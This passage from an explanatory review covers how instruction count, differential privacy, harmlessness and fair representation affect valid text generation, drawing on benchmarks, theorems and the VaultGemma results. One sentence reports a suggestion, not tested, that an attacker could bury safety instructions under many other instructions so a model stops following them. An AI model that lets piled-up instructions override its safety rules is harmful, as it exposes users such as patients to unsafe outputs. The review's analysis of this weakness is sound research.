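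The number of rules had one of the smaller effects on success. Doubling it multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65, which would lower a 95% success rate to about 92.5%. Doubling the length of a long text divided the odds by five. With eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly in a text of eight distinct words but nearly all in a longer text of 64, because it had to make replacements less often in the longer text.

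This supports the idea that added instructions make each other harder to follow even when they are logically unrelated. It also suggests that the number of instructions is a crude measure of their difficulty, since ten rules that rarely apply may reduce success less than three that govern every sentence. For the clinic's assistant, "never name a patient" might have almost no effect on success in a conversation about dosage but a large effect in a summary of a case file, though these studies didn't test anything like that.

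### What helps

If the joint rate behaves roughly like a product, small improvements on each constraint can raise it substantially. Raising eight independent constraints from 80% to 95% each would lift the joint rate from 17% to 66%. Newer models have improved quickly. In Vasileva's tests, the joint rate fell below half at two constraints for GPT-5.2, at three for GPT-5.4 Pro and at seven for GPT-5.5. It fell below half at three for Claude Opus 4.6 and at six for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 also had four times the token limit, without which it would have ranked tenth instead of second. Stronger models have appeared since, so the pass rates in both benchmarks are probably out of date for the best models, though the shape of the decline may well still hold.

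Reasoning before answering also helps. In ComplexIF, it raised Qwen3.5 27B's joint pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, a much bigger gain than Xu and colleagues saw from making the model larger. It also added several thousand tokens per answer.

Vasileva had less success with remedies that needed fewer resources, each tried on three models. Telling models to plan first had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5 got slightly worse. Asking them to check and revise their answers added 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek, but nothing for Claude Opus 4.7. Together, the modest gains from retries and revision allowed for at most one or two more constraints.

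Adding the instructions gradually may work better. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that coding models given several instructions followed more of them when they edited the code over several turns than when they had to satisfy all of them in a single turn. Most of the leading models still scored below 50% with three or more instructions. The paper describes the decline as multiplicative, but a 90% success rate on each instruction would still give 73% for three together. The rates for individual instructions must therefore have been well below 90%, or the instructions must have made each other harder to follow.

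### Conflicts that the benchmarks remove

Both main benchmarks measure performance on compatible constraints. Xu and colleagues discarded every task that their strong models could not solve, and Vasileva rejected combinations that a program could identify as impossible, such as banning the letter "e" while requiring the word "telephone". Neither benchmark can therefore show how often constraints conflict outright.

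Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of random sets of four constraints, 61% of sets of six, 82% of sets of eight, 94% of sets of ten and 98% of sets of twelve. These rates are almost exactly what we would expect if each pair of constraints had a 6% chance of clashing. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of constraints, from 6 pairs among four constraints to 66 among twelve, so the chance of avoiding every clash falls quickly. The 6% figure is specific to this pool of constraints, and some clashes came from quirks of the checkers. But an unscreened list of requirements could easily become impossible to satisfy before accumulated mistakes become the main problem.

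Vasileva also gave the models 444 deliberately impossible tasks and found that they were very consistent in which instruction they broke. They kept a required word even when it contained a forbidden letter, but when one instruction banned digits and another demanded numbers written in digits, they obeyed the ban. The models therefore didn't favor either prohibitions or demands in general, and a developer can't assume that a model will sacrifice the less important requirement.

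The other limitation is the kind of constraint tested. Vasileva excluded tone and factual accuracy because no program could check them reliably. ComplexIF has a second set of 1,471 tasks whose instructions are closer to ordinary requirements, such as staying in character or within a given scope. Models met 90.6% of the individual instructions and passed between 53.0% and 76.5% of the tasks in full. On the 24 tasks with 15 or more instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 met 94.6% of the instructions and passed 51% of the tasks, compared with about 40% expected if it met each instruction independently. That resembles the results for format constraints. However, a language model graded most of these instructions, and it graded all of its instructions for a task in one call, so errors in its judgement could also make passes cluster.

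Applying these findings to harmlessness or factual validity is an inference, but it seems reasonable when the requirement is an instruction in the prompt, since a model that stops following an instruction about sentence count may also stop following a rule about overdoses. Vasileva suggests that an attacker could bury safety instructions under many others, but did not test this. The inference fails for differential privacy, because an instruction in a prompt can't change what the model learned from a patient's record.

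The evidence is mixed on whether format instructions damage the content of an answer. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which a format requirement cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. In Harada and colleagues' coding tasks, the share of working programs stayed fairly stable as style rules were added.

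## Does protecting the training data make valid generation harder?

Private training can protect patients' records where an instruction in a prompt can't, but pass rates don't predict how much it will impair the model. The remaining evidence consists of theorems about learning and measurements of trained models, which seem at first to disagree. According to one 2026 theorem, privacy doesn't make text generation any harder, in an important sense. But the largest open model trained privately from scratch, as of its release in 2025, performed about as well as models trained without privacy protection five years earlier.

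### Generating from a language without knowing which one it is

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models text generation as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, and both players know a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, ….

1. An adversary secretly picks a target language K from the list.
2. At each step, the adversary reveals a string from K. The order is up to the adversary, but every string in K must appear eventually.
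3. After each step, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't revealed yet.
4. The generator succeeds if, from some step on, all its outputs belong to K.

Nobody tells the generator whether its outputs are valid, and it need not know when it has started to succeed.

Suppose there are only two candidate languages, all strings of letters and all strings of even length. The generator can output new even-length strings forever without identifying the correct language, because those strings belong to both.

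In identification, the older and harder version of the game, the learner must name K. With these two candidates, the learner can guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears, then switch. This works eventually, but no fixed number of examples is enough, because the adversary can delay the first odd-length string past any such number.

With infinitely many candidates, identification can fail altogether. For example, the candidates could be the set of all integers and, for every integer s, the set of integers from −s upwards. The adversary reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "−1 upwards", which it must eventually do in case that is the target. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues upwards until the learner names "−2 upwards", and repeats this with −3, −4 and so on. Every integer is eventually revealed, so the right answer was "all integers", but the learner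 has given a wrong answer infinitely often. A generator can succeed on the same stream by always outputting a number larger than any it has seen.

Gold proved in 1967 that identification is impossible even for fairly simple collections of languages, and Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which collections allow it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list.

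Roughly, the generator goes down the list and crosses out any language that lacks a string it has seen. It keeps a remaining language only if every earlier remaining language contains it. Each language it keeps therefore lies inside the previous one, and the generator outputs a new string from the innermost. Any language listed before K that doesn't contain all of K must eventually be crossed out, because the adversary has to reveal a string missing from that language. Once all such languages are gone, the generator keeps K, and every language it keeps after K lies inside K. The innermost language may be a very small part of K, which is allowed because the generator's output doesn't have to be varied.

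### Privacy for the whole stream

This method isn't private, because one string can cross out a language for good. Changing a single record could then change every later output.

Mehrotra and colleagues nevertheless proved that every countable collection remains generatable under ε-differential privacy, even when the guarantee covers the entire stream of outputs. Their algorithm lowers the priority of languages that don't fit the data instead of eliminating them. It consults the data only at steps 1, 64, 729 and so on (the sixth powers). At step k⁶, it counts how many examples lie outside each of the first k languages and adds random noise to each count. If the noisy count for language i exceeds 1/(200i²) of the number of examples, that language moves down one place in the order of priority. The algorithm then intersects the languages in that order for as long as the intersection stays infinite,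 and outputs a random string from the result.

The privacy proof is short. Changing one example changes each of the k counts by at most 1, and the noise has scale k³/ε₀, so the k-th consultation uses up at most k · ε₀/k³ = ε₀/k² of the privacy budget. Over infinitely many consultations this adds up to

ε₀ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = ε₀ · π²/6,

which equals ε if ε₀ = 6ε/π².

As for validity, no example lies outside K, so only noise can move K down. The threshold grows like k⁶ and the noise only like k³, so K eventually stops moving. A language that keeps missing more than its allowed share of examples moves down until it falls behind K. The languages that stay ahead of K together miss so few examples that their intersection with K is infinite. The algorithm therefore includes K among the languages it intersects, and everything it outputs belongs to K.

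This guarantee can take a long time to take effect, though. With ε = 1, the noise in the count for the tenth language stays larger than the threshold until the algorithm has seen about a billion examples. The constants were chosen to simplify the proof, and a practical method would use others, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular speed.

### Why naming the language privately is harder

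Privacy limits identification much more than generation. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that no ε-differentially private algorithm can identify a collection containing two languages that share infinitely many strings if one of them has only finitely many strings that the other lacks. Even a pair as simple as "all strings" and "even-length strings" meets this condition, since every even-length string is also in the first language.

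The proof uses group privacy, by which changing k records can multiply a probability by at most e^(kε). Start with a stream of even-length strings only. The learner must settle on "even length", so the chance that it has answered "all strings" at least half the time shrinks towards zero as the stream goes on. The adversary then inserts odd-length strings at widely spaced steps. Before the k-th insertion, it waits until that chance is below e^(−2kε)/k². The k insertions can raise the chance to at most e^(−kε)/k², and these bounds have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the learner has answered "all strings" at least half the time at only finitely many of these checkpoints. But the adversary also puts back the strings it displaced, so the altered stream eventually contains every string, and "all strings" is the right answer.

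The adversary wins by limiting how often odd-length strings appear. If the examples are instead drawn independently at random from K, these strings appear at a steady rate and soon outweigh the noise. Mehrotra and colleagues showed that, for random examples, privacy does not shrink the set of identifiable collections.

### A fixed number of examples

A clinic can't wait for the limit. It has a certain number of notes and needs to know whether they are enough.

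For a finite collection of languages, a fixed number of examples is enough for ordinary generation, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. The closure of a sample is the set of strings that belong to every candidate language consistent with the sample, so these strings are certain to be valid. The closure dimension, d, is the largest number of distinct examples that can leave the closure finite, so d + 1 distinct examples are always enough.

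With privacy, Mehrotra and colleagues needed about d + k/ε examples for a collection of k languages, ignoring logarithmic factors, and proved that some collections require that many. To see why, suppose there are four languages, and each pair shares an infinite set of strings that the other two lack. A sample from the set shared by L₁ and L₂ could come from either language, so only more strings from that set are safe to generate. Four languages form six pairs, so there are six possible kinds of sample, and each needs a different answer.

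With 20 languages and a region for every set of ten, there are 184,756 different answers. Whatever the sample, a generator must give at least one of these answers with probability at most 1/184,756. If the sample came from that answer's region, however, the generator should give it with probability of at least, say, 2/3. The two samples differ in at most n records, so group privacy requires

2/3 ≤ e^(nε) / 184,756,

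which gives n ≥ 11.7/ε. At ε = 0.1, that is 118 examples, compared with one for a generator that isn't private.

The privacy and validity requirements compound in this case. Privacy alone requires no examples, because a program that ignores its data is perfectly private. Validity alone requires one example, but meeting both requirements takes at least 118.

The matching algorithm picks a set of languages at random, strongly favoring large sets whose intersection contains many of the examples. Adding K to a set makes it larger and never removes an example from the intersection, so the algorithm nearly always picks a set that includes K.

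### When no fixed number is enough

For infinite collections, a generator can need infinitely many more examples if it must also preserve privacy. Wang and Ye (2026) asked in *Private Uniform Language Generation* when a generator can, with probability 1, produce infinitely many new valid strings after seeing a fixed number of distinct examples.

The private generator had to use approximate privacy, which allows a slack δ. Under pure privacy, an output that is impossible for one dataset is impossible for every dataset, because changing the dataset can multiply an output's probability by at most e^(nε), and zero times that factor is still zero. A generator that never errs on any of the candidate languages could therefore output only strings valid in all of them.

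In one example collection, each language is the set of fractions strictly between two endpoints. If the only example seen is 1/2, the interval could be arbitrarily narrow, so only 1/2 is certain to be valid. If the examples are 1/4 and 3/4, every fraction between them is certain to be valid. The closure dimension is 1, and two examples are enough for valid generation without privacy.

With privacy, no fixed number is enough. Wang and Ye trace this to a property they call the nested branching dimension, which is the greatest possible number of levels in a certain kind of tree. One such tree has the interval from 0 to 1 at the top, the intervals from 0 to 1/2 and from 1/2 to 1 below it, and so on, with each interval split in half. In general, each node is an infinite set formed by intersecting languages, each child lies inside its parent, and the children of a node have only finitely many strings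 in common. Each child therefore leaves the generator plenty of safe output, but no infinite output is safe for all the children at once. Here the dimension is infinite because the splitting can continue forever.

To guarantee a valid answer in this collection, the generator must output fractions between its smallest and largest examples. Finding such a fraction privately is a known problem, and the number of examples it requires grows very slowly, but without limit, with the number of possible values.

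Suppose instead that each string has a code of q binary digits and each language contains every string whose code begins with a given prefix. The tree then has only q + 1 levels, and private generation is possible. Wang and Ye's main theorem is that a collection allows private uniform generation if and only if its closure dimension and nested branching dimension are both finite. Neither condition implies the other. For example, language n could consist of the first n strings on a shared list and an infinite list of its own. The nested branching dimension is then 1, but the closure dimension is infinite, because any number of shared strings can leave the target's own list unknown.

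If c is the closure dimension and b the nested branching dimension, then a sufficient number of examples is

c + 1 + O[(b · 2^b / ε) · (b + log(1/(εδ)))],

while any private generator needs at least

max[c + 1, Ω(log* b)].

Here log* b is the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be applied to b to reach 1 or less. The bounds are far apart. For b = 10, the factor b · 2^b is 10,240, while log* b is 3. Some collections are known to need a number of examples proportional to b, but the exact number needed for most collections is unknown.

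The algorithm behind the upper bound finds the strings that would still be safe if it ignored one training example, then two, then three and so on. This gives a shrinking sequence of sets, and changing one example shifts the sequence by at most one place. Wang and Ye prove that the sequence splits into at most 2^b − 1 blocks, and that the sets in each block have infinitely many strings in common. The algorithm chooses a block at random, favoring long ones, and outputs strings common to all its sets. The choice is private because changing one example hardly affects a long block.

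### How fast the errors disappear

A third way to measure the difficulty privacy adds is by how quickly the chance of an error falls as the number of random examples, n, grows. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, found that this rate depends on whether the privacy is pure or approximate. In their table of results, c is a positive constant that can differ from cell to cell, and r(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n.

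| Task | No privacy | Pure privacy | Approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | e^(−r(n)) | e^(−r(n)) | e^(−r(n)) |
| Generation, with helpful public information | e^(−cn) | e^(−c·min(1, ε)·n) | e^(−cn) |
| Generation, without it, for some pairs of languages | e^(−cn) | e^(−r(n)), never e^(−cn) | e^(−cn) |

These results hold for a fixed ε, and the last column also requires that δ not shrink too fast, though any fixed power of 1/n is acceptable. In the middle row, pure privacy at ε = 0.1 could require about ten times as many examples for the same error rate.

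Identification is now the task that privacy does not make harder, which may seem odd. The difference arises because Li and colleagues use random examples and a more forgiving goal. The learner has to name a language that rarely excludes a new example, so for the pair above, "all strings" is always a perfect answer, even if the target is "even length".

Pure privacy makes generation harder because generation relies on detecting that a string is missing. If a valid string has probability 0.01, the chance that it is absent from 1,000 examples is about e^(−10), or 0.005%. An adversary could hide it by changing about ten records, so a private algorithm at ε = 0.1 can be wrong with probability around e^(−1), or 37%. Identification compares the overall error rates of languages, and there the chance of an unlucky sample is already much larger than the error that privacy adds.

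The "helpful public information" limits how far the generator must look down a fixed list of all strings to find an invalid string in every unsuitable language. Without this limit, a purely private generator can fail on one of two nearly identical sources. For example, one source might produce only odd-numbered strings, while a second is identical except that its rarest strings are even-numbered. Once all the common odd-numbered strings have appeared, the only new valid strings from the second source are even-numbered, which are all invalid for the first. The share of examples that differ between the sources can be arbitrarily small, so a purely private generator that works for the second must keep making mistakes on the first. The slack δ removes this problem, as long as δ isn't exponentially small in n.

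### Why privacy can be both free and costly

The intervals of fractions show how both results can be right. They form a countable collection, so Mehrotra and colleagues' algorithm will eventually generate valid fractions from any of them with pure privacy. Wang and Ye prove that no fixed number of examples is enough, even with approximate privacy, although two are enough without privacy. The algorithm can take longer for intervals further down the list, but a fixed sample size has to work for every interval at once.

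Whether validity and privacy conflict depends on whether success is defined in the limit or with a fixed sample size. For this collection of languages, a generator can achieve both in the limit, but not with a fixed sample size. A clinic has a fixed number of patients, so the second result seems closer to its situation, although real languages are probably less awkward than the ones in this collection.

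In practice, it matters at least as much whether the generator can choose what to say. In all these games it can, so it can stick to strings that are valid under every plausible language. The clinic's assistant might do the same if asked to write any realistic practice case. But if a doctor asks for the dose of a rare drug, the assistant has to give the one right answer, which makes the task more like identification.

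### What private training does to a real model

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model trained from the start with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). The model has 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To keep the noise added for privacy from obscuring the training signal, the researchers averaged each update over about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Over 100,000 updates, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset.

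They compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without privacy, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

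VaultGemma's largest relative loss is in recalling facts, where it kept 28% of the ordinary model's score. The other three tests are multiple choice, so guessing raises the scores, but VaultGemma still kept more than 28% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing on each of them. We would expect this pattern if privacy mainly suppresses information that appears in few records.

Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also tests Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is twice the size. The models wrote Wikipedia articles, and an automated judge checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's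 claims, 50.3% of Gemma 2's and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although the real articles didn't exist when it was trained. On AI topics, VaultGemma reached 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but at least six points behind the other two Gemma models.

Sinha and colleagues detected no memorised training text in their differentially private Gemma model, while every other Gemma model had some. But the formal guarantee is weaker than "ε = 2" suggests, because it covers one sequence at a time. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources supplied each document fewer than three times. For seven copies of a sequence, the guarantee allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million.

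Group privacy also shows why rare facts are harder to learn. Suppose a model would produce a particular detail with a probability of one in a million if the detail were absent from its training data, and we want it to produce that detail half the time. The m training sequences containing the detail must then raise the probability by a factor of 500,000, which requires e^(mε) ≥ 500,000. At ε = 2, m must be at least 7. Better training methods cannot lower this minimum, which applies equally to a patient's telephone number and to the dose of a rare drug.

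Actual training needs far more repetition. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for large models, since the facts appeared only 580 times per pass altogether and there was little data to average out the noise.

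Private fine-tuning does less damage because it leaves existing knowledge mostly intact. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were newer than the model's original training data. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims on the AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the model mostly failed to learn the new facts, and the share was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below where it started. On articles from the model's original training data, private fine-tuning made no significant difference.

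Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise also makes the model less certain about the next word. The privately trained models spread their probability over more possible words, which makes wrong words more likely. But the test required a full article on every topic, and they didn't try training the models to abstain when they lacked the information. Some of the false claims may therefore concern facts the models hadn't learned, which a model allowed to abstain would have left out.

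## Do harmlessness and fair representation make valid generation harder?

Unlike privacy, which limits how a generator may use its examples, harmlessness and representativeness limit what it may output, so they could conflict more directly with validity. Researchers have added both requirements to the generation game. Without them, valid generation is eventually possible for every countable collection of languages. A harmlessness requirement can make the game impossible to win. The generator can still win under a representativeness requirement for finitely many separate groups, but it may need many more examples.

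### A game with a harmful language

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second hidden language to the game. The adversary picks a true language K from one list of candidates and a harmful language H from another. At each step it reveals a string labeled "in K" or "in H", and it must eventually reveal every string in each language. The languages can overlap, so the adversary may label a string valid early on and harmful much later.

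The safe outputs are the strings in K but not in H, written K \ H. From some step on, the generator must output only new safe strings if there are infinitely many, and always abstain if there are finitely many or none. It must abstain in the finite case because the adversary will eventually reveal every safe string, leaving nothing new to output.

Gold showed that learners can identify many more languages if they see non-members as well as members, so the harmful examples ought to help. But the learner here sees only some of the non-members, because strings that are neither valid nor harmful never appear in this game. Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that for some collections no learner can identify K \ H. They also concluded that safe generation is impossible in general, and a small example confirms this.

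### Knowing when to abstain

Let K be the set of all positive integers, and suppose the generator is given K. H is either all the positive integers or, for some unknown n, the even numbers together with every number from 1 to n. If H is all the positive integers, no number is safe and the generator must abstain. Otherwise, the odd numbers above n are safe and the generator must output them.

The adversary reveals the positive integers one by one as members of K. Meanwhile, it does the following with H:

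1. Start with n = 1, and reveal the even numbers and the numbers up to n as harmful.
2. Continue with the even numbers until the generator outputs a number instead of abstaining.
3. Raise n past that number, reveal everything up to the new n as harmful, and go back to step 2.

The generator fails whether or not it eventually abstains for good, however much computing power it has. If it does, n stops growing, so infinitely many odd numbers are safe and the generator never outputs any of them. If it keeps outputting numbers, n grows forever, so every positive integer is harmful and the generator should have stopped.

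Telling the generator after each output whether it was harmful wouldn't help, because the adversary could always answer "yes" and raise n to match. A clinic whose only evidence about harm was a growing file of complaints would be in a similar position, because it couldn't tell whether the complaints would ever stop.

The same family is easy if the generator doesn't have to abstain. It can output an odd number larger than any number it has seen. If H stops at n, these outputs are safe once the adversary has revealed the harmful numbers up to n. If H contains everything, the generator outputs harmful numbers forever, but the relaxed rule allows this. Anastasopoulos and colleagues use the relaxed rule in one of their proofs, but they consider harmful output unacceptable when no safe output exists, which seems right for a medical assistant. An assistant that always abstained would never break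 the harmlessness rule, but it would be useless whenever a safe answer existed. The impossible part is to abstain exactly when only finitely many safe answers exist.

### A conflict that remains without abstention

Dropping the duty to abstain doesn't always make the game winnable. Suppose the candidates are as follows, for unknown numbers j and k:

- K is the even numbers plus the first k odd numbers, or else all positive integers.
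- H is the multiples of four plus the first j even numbers, or else all even numbers.

A generator could satisfy validity or harmlessness alone without seeing any examples. It could output even numbers to be valid, since every possible K contains all of them, or odd numbers to be harmless, since no possible H contains any.

No generator can guarantee both. The adversary starts with small j and k and immediately reveals the first k odd numbers. The only safe new outputs are then even numbers that aren't multiples of four, such as 102, so the generator must eventually output one. The adversary responds by adding another odd number to K and more even numbers to H, then waits for the next such output. If this goes on forever, K contains all the positive integers and H all the even ones, so only odd numbers were ever safe, but the generator has output even numbers infinitely often.

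In this case, validity and harmlessness interact as strongly as they could, because each requirement alone needs no examples, but no number of examples is enough to meet both.

Knowing exactly what counts as harmful would solve this problem. Anastasopoulos and colleagues mention the set of all strings containing "bomb", where a generator can check for itself whether a string is harmful. The generator can then delete the harmful strings from every candidate for K, discard any candidate with only finitely many strings left, and play the ordinary game with the rest. But if the generator must also abstain correctly, even a known H may not be enough. Let H be the even numbers, and let K be either the even numbers plus the first k odd numbers or all positive integers. For any finite k, the generator must eventually abstain, and each time it does, the adversary can add another odd number to K.

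| What the generator knows about H | Must abstain when necessary | Need not abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which strings are harmful | Can be impossible | Always possible |
| Only a list of candidates | Can be impossible | Can be impossible |
| A list of candidates, and that K \ H is infinite for every possible pair | Always possible | Always possible |

The bottom row is the main tractable case that Anastasopoulos and colleagues found. Their generator guesses each language cautiously, taking the smallest plausible K and the largest plausible H, and outputs a string from the difference. Choosing the largest H is a mistake, since there may be no largest candidate, and a large candidate can still omit part of the true H. The result holds if the generator instead picks the first H on the list that contains every harmful example so far. Any earlier candidate that omits part of the true H eventually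 drops out, so the guess settles on a language that contains all of it. Without the guarantee about K \ H, subtracting too large an H from too small a K may leave nothing, and the generator will then abstain even though safe strings exist.

Safe generation is also possible if every candidate K shares only finitely many strings with every candidate H. The adversary eventually reveals all the shared strings, and every new valid string after that is harmless.

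Anastasopoulos and colleagues also considered collections in which the generator can identify both K and H. With unlimited computing power, it could then work out whether to abstain. An actual program can't, because it would have to distinguish an infinite supply of safe strings from a finite one, and no program can do that for every pair of languages, even in the limit. Anastasopoulos and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that deciding whether K \ H is empty would solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). That argument is too weak for a game played in the limit, because the program could abstain until it found a safe string.

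### Is safe generation as hard as identification?

Anastasopoulos and colleagues' main theorem is that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. They try to prove this by building an identifier out of a safe generator. The identifier keeps a list of the candidate languages that fit the examples so far. To compare two candidates M and N, it runs the safe generator with M as the true language and N as the harmful one. If the output belongs to M and not to N, then M isn't contained in N. Otherwise, the identifier concludes that M is contained in N. It sorts the list so that each language comes before any that contain it, and guesses the first one.

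The proof does not hold. It assumes that after some step the safe generator is right about every pair of languages, and that by some step the examples have ruled out every wrong language that could come before K. But each pair has its own success time and each wrong language has its own elimination time. If the collection is infinite, these times may have no maximum, even though each one is finite. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a library of computer-checked proofs about this game, defines generation in the limit so that the success time may depend on both the target and the order of the examples.

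A counterexample shows that the gap is serious. Let the strings be pairs of positive integers (a, b). Language n contains the pairs in which a is at most n, and one more language contains all pairs. The proof addresses the version in which the generator need not abstain. Safe generation is easy in that version, because the generator can output a new pair whose first number is the largest it has seen in K. For example, if K is language 5 and H is language 3, it soon outputs only pairs that begin with 5.

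Identification is impossible for the same collection. As with the integers from −s upwards, the adversary can move to the next language whenever the learner names the current one, and the correct language is the set of all pairs. The proposed identifier can keep failing even if it compares languages perfectly, because some smaller language always fits the examples and comes before the correct one.

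As a statement about a safe generator that works for every collection, the theorem is true, but only because no such generator exists.

With the duty to abstain, the link to identification mostly holds, and the proof uses the adversary from the integer example. By Angluin's condition, any collection that doesn't allow identification includes a language L such that every finite sample from L also fits some smaller language in the collection. Let K be L, and let the adversary reveal harmful examples from a smaller language until the generator outputs something. The adversary then switches to another smaller language that contains every example so far and one more string of L. The generator fails for the same reason as before, provided that each smaller language leaves out infinitely many strings of L.

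That proviso matters, for example, when the candidate languages are the set of all positive integers and every set formed by removing one integer from it. No language then has more than one string that another lacks, so a generator that always abstains is correct, even though identification is still impossible.

### Fair representation

In Peale and colleagues' definition of representative generation, the generator outputs a probability distribution at every step. The generator is α-representative if each group's probability is always within α of the group's share of the distinct examples so far. With α = 0.1, a group that makes up 30% of the examples must have a probability between 20% and 40%.

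Representativeness alone is easy to achieve, because the generator could repeat a random example from its data. But validity in this game requires new strings, so the two requirements conflict when a group has no new strings left in the closure of the examples, where every string is guaranteed to be valid.

A group is exhausted if the closure contains no new strings from it. A generator that outputs only new strings from the closure must give every exhausted group a probability of zero. With α = 0.1, a group's share can change by at most 10 percentage points, so one exhausted group that makes up 15% of the examples breaks the limit. Two exhausted groups with 8% each also break it if there is only one other group, because that group would have to rise from 84% to 100%. With two other groups, each could take on eight points and stay within the limit.

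A sample is therefore bad if an exhausted group has a share above α, or if the exhausted groups' total share is more than α times the number of other groups. The group closure dimension is the size of the largest bad sample. For separate groups, Peale and colleagues proved that one more distinct example than this dimension is enough, whatever the target and the order of the examples. If bad samples can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough.

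For a finite collection of languages and finitely many separate groups, the dimension is always finite. A group with infinitely many strings in the closure never runs out of new ones. A group with only 50 strings there can make up at most 5% of 1,000 distinct examples, so leaving it out makes little difference once there are enough examples.

The result extends to any countable collection of languages with finitely many separate groups. The number of examples needed may then depend on the target, but not on the order in which the adversary reveals them. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation*, showed how to reduce these numbers to the point where no generator can need fewer examples for one target without needing more for another. Li and Zhang repaired a gap in the published proof of Charikar and Pabbaraju's corresponding result without groups, leaving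 the algorithm and the guarantee unchanged.

Representativeness thus seems much easier to combine with validity than harmlessness is. One reason is that a generator can always calculate the group shares it must match, but it may never learn exactly which strings belong to the harmful language.

### What representation can cost

Requiring fair representation of just two groups is enough to make generation much harder when the number of examples is fixed. In Peale and colleagues' example, the strings are the integers, and the groups are the positive integers and the rest. Every candidate language contains zero, all the negative integers and its own set of positive integers. A generator that only has to be valid needs no examples, because it can output negative integers forever.

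Suppose the adversary shows only positive integers. A representative generator must then output positive integers too, so it has to work out which ones are valid. Peale and colleagues choose the positive parts of the languages so that no fixed number of examples is enough to do this. For example, the positive parts could form the earlier collection, in which language n combines the first n strings on a shared list with an infinite list of its own.

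Here a generator can meet either validity or representativeness alone without any examples, but no fixed number of examples is enough to meet both for every target. Because the collection is countable and there are only two groups, a generator can still meet both for every target if the number of examples can depend on the target. Privacy and validity can behave the same way.

With infinitely many groups, representation can fail even in the limit, and even if the generator knows the language. Suppose the groups contain 2, 4, 8, 16 strings and so on, and the adversary reveals them one group at a time. Once it has revealed the whole group of 16, that group makes up 16 of the 30 examples, or 53%, and has no new strings left. With α = 0.5, the generator must either repeat an old string or leave out a group that is too large to omit. This happens again at the end of every group. Peale and colleagues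 rule out such cases by requiring that only finitely many of a language's strings belong to groups, or overlaps between groups, that contain only finitely many strings from that language. Representative generation is then possible in the limit for any countable collection of groups, even overlapping ones.

These results show that suitable outputs exist, but a generator can't always find them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator needs only a finite number of queries at each step, each checking whether a given string belongs to a given language. Peale and colleagues proved that such queries aren't enough for representation, even if the generator can also check which group a string belongs to. For any α below 0.5, every deterministic generator of this kind fails on some case with one candidate language and two groups.

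The adversary in the proof decides what is in the language as the generator makes queries. When the generator queries an unfamiliar string, the adversary puts it in the language and in group 2. In at least half of the steps, the adversary reveals a string that the generator has never queried and puts it in group 1. Group 1 therefore makes up at least half of the examples, but the generator's queries never identify an unseen string in it. If the generator outputs only strings from group 2, it isn't representative. If it outputs an unseen string it hasn't queried, the adversary puts that string outside the language.

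Group 1 never runs out of strings, so the generator fails only because it can't find the right ones. A classifier that labels each text's group may therefore not be enough for a practical system, because the generator also needs a way to produce new valid texts from a chosen group.

### Representation and breadth

Breadth requires a generator to cover all or a large part of the language. A generator can be representative without being broad. If a third of its examples show cats, it must produce cats about a third of the time, but it can keep to one breed. It can also ignore any group whose share is below α. Peale and colleagues point out that a generator can also be broad without being representative, for example if it eventually covers every animal but produces a thousand pictures of cats for every picture of another animal.

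Full breadth conflicts with validity much more than representation does. Peale and colleagues cite a proof that the strictest form of breadth is as hard as identification. This makes sense because a generator that must produce everything in K and nothing outside it has to distinguish what belongs to K from what doesn't.

A weaker measure of breadth is the share of K's first n strings that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. According to earlier work summarised in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), a single valid generator can guarantee a share of 1/2 for every target in any countable collection. No generator can guarantee more, mostly because of how the game is scored. The generator gets no credit for strings the adversary has already revealed, and the two take turns, giving one string each. If the generator could output nine strings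 per turn, it could guarantee 9/10.

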